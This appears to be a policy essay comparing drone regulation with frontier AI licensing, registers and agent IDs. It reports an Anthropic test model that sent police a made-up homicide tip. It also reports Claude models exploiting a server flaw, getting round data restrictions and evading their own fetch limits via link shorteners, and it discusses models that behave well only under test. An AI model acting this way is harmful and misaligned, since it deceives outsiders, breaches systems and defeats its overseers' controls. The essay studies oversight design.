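On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians review the decisions afterwards for the next 400 patients, and then check a weekly sample.

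The drone sequence fits Utah's case well. The law ordinarily reserves prescribing for licensed clinicians, so Utah had a prohibition to relax. A wrong acne cream does limited damage, and a doctor can judge each decision. The early cases can also provide some evidence of the error rate. If physicians found no serious errors in the first 100 cases, they could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below about 3 per cent, and after 500 clean cases, below about 0.6 per cent. But the published stages depend on the number of patients, which is reassuring only if the system must also meet an error limit before supervision loosens.

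California issues separate permits for testing driverless cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and offering them to the public. It can also withdraw part of a permission. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. A week later its cars were still operating on city streets, according to Fortune in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

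Waymo had a strong record by then. Its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. That average was little guide to how the cars would behave at a closed freeway, so the restriction made sense even with the good overall record. California could respond proportionately because a freeway is easy to separate from a city street. The uses of a general-purpose model have no such clear boundaries. A regulator could order a developer to block hacking requests, for example, but people might get round the block by describing their requests as security research.

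### Checking a safety case

A frontier model licence would probably depend on a safety case, and the best evidence of how hard safety cases are to check comes from a voluntary exercise.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. In the section on misalignment, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring would probably catch or limit much of the harm. It also lists reasons for doubt, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would undermine much of the evidence.

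Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

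This result is awkward for a licensing body. A model may be safe enough today because it can't do much harm, but that argument weakens with every improvement. The limits of a model's capability can also be hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on what the model could do, because the tasks were not hard enough.

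The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's.

Greater access improved the assessment but made it harder for the public to follow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's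 Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR had been more critical of the previous edition. In February, Anthropic had argued that the risk from automated research was very low, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this claim.

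Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. A government licensing body would solve the last problem, because the developer would need its approval. It could also read trade secrets in full and keep them confidential, as aviation regulators do. But it would have to hire from the same small group of experts, and its reviewers would find the evidence just as ambiguous.

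Reviewing documents would not be enough. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself but had not noticed it earlier. An inspector who regularly sent test requests through the filters might have found it in the first month.

When the FAA refused to let Astraeus film at night in 2014, it could name the missing evidence, which was proof that the pilot could see the drone and nearby obstacles under the proposed lights. Licensing frontier AI is harder because nobody can yet name a test that would show a model has no hidden goals.

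### A three-stage licence

The example company has $2 billion in annual revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. In this scenario, Congress has prohibited large developers from testing or releasing such a model without a licence. The licence belongs to the company and lists the models it covers. The figures below are illustrative.

| | Contained testing | Limited access | Wide access |
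|---|---|---|---|
| Entry evidence | Security plan for the weights; test machines with no route to the internet | Safety case; test results with safeguards on and off | Three months of limited access with no unresolved serious incident |
| Conditions | Company staff and approved testers only; full records | Up to 200 vetted organisations, through an API | Anyone, through an API |
| Checks | Inspectors try to reach the internet from the test machines | Regulator tries to bypass the safeguards and reads a sample of monitoring records | Surprise tests each quarter; annual audit |
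| Expiry | Six months | Six months | One year, or sooner after a large gain in capability |

The contained-testing stage exists because of incidents like Anthropic's, in which the harm happened before release. Its checks are physical and quick. An inspector can check in an afternoon whether a test machine has a working internet connection, without any theory of how the model works.

The company then submits a safety case. For hacking, the regulator could adapt the threshold OpenAI uses for its "Critical" category. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. Under the licence, a developer in that position would have to assume that its model had reached the threshold and show that its safeguards were strong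 enough for such a model.

The regulator has 45 days to decide. If it misses the deadline, the company stays at its current stage and can ask a court to order a decision. Automatic approval would be quicker, but it would let through the most difficult cases because they take longest to examine.

Suppose that six weeks into limited access the regulator's testers get the model to write working attacks on a common type of server. The regulator suspends the model's hacking functions for all 200 customers and leaves the rest of the service running, much as California barred Waymo from freeways but let it keep driving on city streets. The company strengthens its filters, the testers can't get past them, and wide access begins after three months. Ten months later an update makes the model much better at hacking. The update goes back to limited access while customers keep the older version.

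Publishing the weights would need a separate decision, because no later stage could narrow the permission. Users could remove the safeguards, so the relevant evidence would be tests run without them, such as AISI's.

Staged licensing delays wider release. This company spends three months on limited access, where OpenAI planned to spend days, and a foreign competitor might use the time to catch up. The regulator would also need many staff, even though there are few developers. Reviewing thirty models a year at three stages would mean 90 reviews. If each took five people three months, as assumed earlier, the regulator would need about 113 full-time reviewers, not counting renewals. It could shorten the limited stage for companies whose earlier records had proved accurate when inspectors checked them.

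The licence also needs a way to become less burdensome. The FAA had already issued about 1,800 night waivers 32 months before it dropped the waiver requirement, and nothing forced it to act sooner. Frontier AI will never produce that many licences, so the trigger for considering a general rule has to work with small numbers. Once the regulator has imposed the same condition on ten models from at least four developers, and inspectors have found that the condition works, the regulator could have six months to propose a general rule or publish its reasons for waiting.

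A requirement to keep test machines off the internet, for example, would pass that test early, because it means the same thing for every model and inspectors can verify it. It could soon become a general rule for all large developers. Regulators would have to judge case by case for much longer whether safeguards are strong enough, because the answer changes with each model.

Eventually the regulator might let less capable models reach the market on a declaration alone, as Part 107 did for light drones, but it would need a test to separate them from the rest. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, so a stronger successor could not score higher on that test. A drone's weight has no such upper limit, but an AI regulator would have to keep building harder tests to know where its dividing line was.

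## What drone identification and enforcement imply for AI registers

A government could set up an AI register much sooner than a licensing system, because registration doesn't require judging safety. The FAA's drone website took more than 500,000 registrations within months of opening. But investigators could seldom use the register alone to identify who had flown a particular drone, and the FAA later added Remote ID to close part of that gap. Whether an AI register would do better depends largely on whether it lists developers, models or running agents. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks themselves, such as filling in web forms or writing and running code.

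### Developers, models and agents

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's booking system and copies patient records. The hospital notices and calls the police.

| What the register lists | Drone counterpart | What the police could learn | What they still would not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Operator | How to contact each large developer | Whose model it was |
| Models | Aircraft | The model's abilities and safeguards, if they know which model it was | Who was using it |
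| Running agents | Flight | Which session did it, and which company ran it | The user's name, unless that company provides it |

New York has opened a register of large developers, and the FRONTIER Act would create a federal one. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) compares such lists with company registration, where each company names someone who can accept legal papers on its behalf, which makes the company easier to sue. Naming such a person would add little for Anthropic or Google, which are easy to find, but it could help with an obscure developer.

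McKernon and colleagues want governments to keep a register of models. A developer would register each qualifying model before deployment and check the entry twice a year. The entry would cover the model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, its functions, the developer's own test results, its security, and whether anyone can download the weights. They propose no licence or safety standard, so developers would mostly report what they already know.

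In the hospital case, the register entry could show whether the model was good at hacking and how its developer monitored it after release. But millions of people may use the same AI model at once, so learning which model the intruder used is more like learning a drone's make than its serial number, which identifies one machine.

Only a record of the individual session could lead the police to the user. Agent registers would therefore be the most useful of the three after an incident, but also the most intrusive and the easiest to evade.

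### Weight and compute

Registers of AI developers and models need a rule for who must sign up. Owners must register drones that weigh more than 0.55 pounds, and EU chemical suppliers must register substances they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. Police can check a drone's weight after a crash, and that weight stays the same from year to year.

AI laws often use compute instead, with thresholds of 10^26 operations in California and 10^25 in the EU. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

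Modern training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it gets better at tasks such as coding by receiving rewards for good answers. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that Anthropic has clarified that its figure includes the later training. The figure therefore isn't low because Anthropic shifted work into a stage it didn't count.

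凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports a policy argument by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He said better algorithms have produced much of the recent progress, so a cut-off of 10^26 FLOPs used alone could miss capable models. He added that reliance on this threshold had already left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. The basis for this example is unclear, because the incident involved OpenAI's models and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data. His general point holds for Anthropic's own models, whose figures he knows.

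Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, were trained with more than 10^26 operations. If he is right, California's law would still cover Anthropic as a developer, but a register of models above 10^26 would omit most of what the company released in 2026. The threshold problem is therefore worse for a register of models than for a register of developers.

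This problem also gets worse with time. Nesov estimated that training improvements available in 2026 gave about three times as much effective compute. If that is right, the example company could now match its 3 × 10^26 model with about 10^26 operations, and one more small improvement would let it do so below the threshold.

A growing number of models exceed the same threshold. The research group Epoch AI identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26. It projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Those numbers rest partly on outside estimates of compute, which Anthropic says have been too high for Claude. Officials can check a drone's weight by weighing it, but to check a developer's compute figure they have to inspect the company's records.

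Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently, and he considers that effect reasonable. In October, David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that Anthropic's draft bill, which uses this threshold, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

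Sacks is probably right that many more companies will train models of that size. Whether the bill would burden them depends on how it defines a large developer, since a start-up could cross the compute threshold years before it became large. The lower threshold would also work for only a limited time. Two more improvements of the size Nesov describes would cut the compute needed for a given ability to a ninth, which is almost the tenfold difference between 10^26 and 10^25.

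### Revenue, ability or the whole company

Revenue is easier to verify because accountants already check it, but it is a poor measure of danger. The FRONTIER Act's middle tier requires both $1 billion of AI spending and $50 million of revenue over three years. A start-up that had spent $2 billion on AI and sold almost nothing would fall outside that tier, even if its model were dangerous.

Measuring a model's ability directly would come closer to the harm officials worry about. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would cross each limit only after reaching a set milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan welcomed the work on shared measures but pointed out that pretraining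 loss does not account for reinforcement learning.

A register that used pretraining loss as its threshold would have treated OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 alike. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the two models had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of ability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

A limit on pretraining would also encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Drone makers respond to thresholds too. DJI sells camera drones that weigh 249 grams, a gram under the registration limit. A lighter drone does less damage when it falls, but a model kept under a compute threshold may be as dangerous as one above it.

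A broad ability score avoids the problem with loss, but nobody knows the score until someone tests the finished model. By then the developer may have been using it internally for weeks.

The simplest solution is to choose developers by size and then list every model they release, however small. This entity-based approach, which Ball and Ramakrishnan favour, would have put all of Anthropic's 2026 models on the register, including those below 10^26 operations. McKernon and colleagues would instead let developers group models into families and keep full information only for the most capable ones. That saves paperwork, but small models cause incidents too, and a short entry for each would cost a large company almost nothing.

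Entity-based coverage still misses a small firm with a very efficient training method. A second rule could require registration of any model that scores above a set threshold on, say, a hacking test, whoever built it. The government would need to test models it suspects qualify, since a small firm might not know that its model did, or might avoid testing it.

### How an agent identifier would work

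Researchers began designing identifiers for AI agents in 2024. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes an identifier that links an action to a particular agent and to its user, developer and deployer (the company that runs the system for users). An "agent card" could carry further information.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea in more detail, proposing an ID for each "instance", which is roughly one user's chat session. The paper compares this ID to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that plane's maintenance and incident history. But a session can end within minutes, so the temporary session ID that the FAA planned for Remote ID is a closer counterpart.

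Suppose the wedding photographer asks an AI agent to book a hotel near the venue. Under a design like theirs, the process could go as follows:

1. The deployer creates an ID for her session. It contains a unique string of characters and some attributes, such as the deployer's name and a link to the system's safety documentation.
2. The deployer signs the ID digitally, and the agent sends it to the hotel's website with the booking request.
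3. The website checks the signature and decides whether to accept the request.
4. If the agent books 50 rooms instead of one, the hotel reports the ID. The deployer can then stop that session and look up the photographer's account.

The hotel never needs the user's name. Remote ID works similarly, since a bystander can read a drone's serial number but only the FAA can match it to an owner. With AI agents, however, a private company would hold the records linking an ID to a user. If the company's own staff or tests caused the incident, investigators would depend on the party they were investigating. A government directory would avoid that conflict, but it would also give officials a central record of whose agents did what.

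Some agents start other agents. Chan and colleagues suggest linking each new agent's ID to its parent's, so that an investigator who caught one agent in a large influence campaign could trace the rest to the same user.

They also consider how someone might cheat. An attacker could try to alter an ID on its way to the website, but the encryption that websites already use would prevent this. An attacker could also invent an ID and attribute it to a real company, but a digital signature would expose the fake. Copying a genuine ID onto a different agent is harder to stop. The deployer would have to tie the ID to what the agent sends, and existing standards for tracing digital content offer one way to do so.

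These protections don't help if an agent sends no ID. Someone who runs a model on their own computer has no deployer to issue one and can leave it out, just as a smuggler can fly an old drone without a Remote ID module. The paper therefore recommends limited experiments in high-impact settings, such as payments and contact with real people. A payment service might restrict how often agents without an ID can use it, but not block them.

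*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares agent IDs to the numbers an operating system assigns to running programs, which let it stop one misbehaving program without shutting down the computer. An agent's ID could allow a similarly targeted response to an incident. As agents take on more complex work, businesses might also demand more information from them.

According to the same paper, one practical difficulty with enforcement is that ordinary software has no such IDs, and extending them to all of it may be infeasible. A website that serves both agents and ordinary programs therefore couldn't treat every missing ID as a sign of trouble. The police have the same problem with drones missing from DiSCVR.

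As of November 2025, it was too early to tell whether agent identity schemes would be effective or practical at scale, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The unsolved problems included cost, integration with existing systems, and resistance to tampering.

### The false police tip

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed incidents that show what such an ID could and couldn't have done. In one test, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a police tip form.

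Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive, but according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), it had not forbidden submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

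The timeline was as follows:

- **18 July:** The model submitted the tip at about 11:30 at night. The police system marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.
- **28 September:** Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).
- **7 October:** Anthropic told the police, who then found the tip in the website's records, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

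The police called the delay "unacceptable". It came to 81 days, of which 72 passed before Anthropic noticed.

With an ID, a detective who opened the tip could have seen that it came from an Anthropic test, but nobody had opened it. A website could also use IDs to reject all agents automatically. A police tip line has good reason to do that, and in this case blocking the tip would have been more useful than tracing it.

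The incident also shows that a model register with a compute threshold could leave out models that matter. Anthropic has not published the training compute for Haiku 4.5, but it was probably below 10^26 operations, since Haiku is the company's line of small, cheap models.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got round restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web-fetching tool.

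IDs would have helped more in some of these cases than in others. The server's owner could have found the agent's ID in the logs after the break-in, if the agent had sent one. The owner of the restricted data could have blocked an agent that kept trying. But with the shortened links, the limit was on Anthropic's side, and the owner of the website receiving the request might have noticed nothing wrong. Only the developer's records could have shown that the model had evaded a rule.

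Anthropic considered the impact of all these cases minimal and notified every government agency involved. It also switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. Those steps seem reasonable, but by then the affected organisations had gone weeks without knowing what had happened.

One of Anthropic's earlier break-ins took even longer to surface. It happened in January, and the company found it in August. The same outside partner had built the evaluations behind all four break-ins, so an ID showing only the model's developer would have left out a company that investigators needed to talk to.

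Drone enforcement usually begins when someone near the flight makes a report. With AI agents, the people affected may not know that anything has happened, while the developer has a full log. A duty to search those logs regularly would therefore probably do more than an ID to uncover incidents. A 72-hour deadline for telling the police would have cut only six days from the 81-day delay, because the 72 hours would have started when Anthropic found the tip. A monthly search could have cut more than a month.

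### Privacy

Privacy objections to agent IDs are stronger than those to Remote ID. In *Brennan v. Dickson*, the court upheld the drone rule largely because flights happen in public view, are short and leave no stored record. An agent might act for one person all day, booking medical appointments, moving money and answering letters. Attaching an ID to each of those actions and logging them could create the lasting record that the court found missing from the drone rule.

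*Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds the concern that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users. For example, an ID could show a thief that an agent runs a model with a known weakness.

Chan and colleagues reply that an ID could show different information to different parties. A hotel could see that a known company runs the agent, while only government authorities could obtain the user's identity. Deployers might include a user's identity only in high-stakes settings, such as when an agent controls critical infrastructure. Each session would also have its own ID, so two websites couldn't easily work out that they had dealt with the same person.

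This is a good answer for ordinary bookings, but it depends on the authorities keeping to the original purpose. The paper concedes that anyone who obtains a user's identity could pass it on. In 2023 the FAA let other government bodies use owners' details from its register for investigations unrelated to aviation. A law on agent IDs could reduce this risk by listing the permitted uses and requiring a court order for access to names.

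It would also have to set how long deployers keep the records, and the incidents of 2026 make this difficult. If Anthropic had deleted its test logs after 30 days, it would never have found the false tip. Even the six months in the FAA's abandoned plan for internet-based Remote ID would have been too short for the January break-in. One compromise would be to keep a company's own test logs for years and customers' records for a much shorter time, since the tests raise few privacy concerns.

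### Fines and the size of developers

A register works only if staying off it is worse than joining. The FAA can fine drone operators up to $75,000 per violation, which could ruin a photographer who works alone. AI penalties have to be high enough to influence much larger firms.

The EU's maximum penalty of 3 per cent of global turnover equals about 11 days' revenue for any company large enough for the percentage to apply. New York's maximum for a repeated violation, $3 million, equals about 13 hours' revenue for the example company, which has revenue of $2 billion a year. The largest penalty in the recent American bills is the Lieu–Moran bill's $20 million a day for disobeying a shutdown order. That is more than three times the example company's daily revenue, so the company would almost certainly obey.

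The same $20 million would matter much less to the largest developers. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or more than $100 million a day. The company spent $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate of growth, a fine fixed in dollars can become trivial within a few years. McKernon and colleagues propose setting fines as a percentage of annual turnover instead, as the EU does.

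They also suggest a second penalty that may be more effective. Businesses that use a frontier model would have to check that its developer had registered it. A developer that did not register would lose customers without the government having to prove anything in court, as long as officials also checked some of those businesses.

### Open weights and foreign developers

The customer check is also the best way to reach a foreign developer with no office or assets in the country. An American agency might never collect a fine from such a company, but it could penalise a domestic bank or cloud provider for using an unregistered model. The EU has similar leverage because it can restrict a model's access to its market.

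Open weights are harder to control. A register can record that a developer published a model, along with its test results, but not who later downloads the weights and removes the safeguards, or which altered versions they share. A cloud provider could check which models its customers run, though this would somewhat reduce their privacy, and nobody would check models on home computers.

Websites might also create some pressure for AI agents to carry IDs. Chan and colleagues point to HTTPS, the system that lets a browser confirm it has reached the genuine site. It became normal without central enforcement because browsers, search engines and others pushed for it. If banks and shops gave faster service to agents with a valid ID, most deployers would have a commercial reason to provide one. People running open-weight models for ordinary purposes might then look for a service that issues IDs.

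A criminal would have no such reason, but the IDs could still help the police indirectly. The FAA values DiSCVR chiefly because it lets officers rule out drones whose owners have complied with the rules. Agent IDs could similarly let a hospital's security staff set aside identified traffic and examine the rest, although for years the rest would include much harmless software.

Secret training projects are a different problem. backslashN worries that Anthropic's figures undermine proposals for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. One such proposal, Plan A, assumed that governments could safely let developers publish better algorithms because governments would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit those algorithms. If training a frontier model takes less compute than the plan's designers expected, a smaller, unmonitored cluster might be enough.

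Nesov was less alarmed. He thought that training a model at the level of Fable 5 would take about 10^26 operations even with the newest methods, and that a stronger model would take more. On his estimate, monitoring large clusters would still catch anyone trying to match the strongest models of 2026, though the margin would shrink with each improvement in training.
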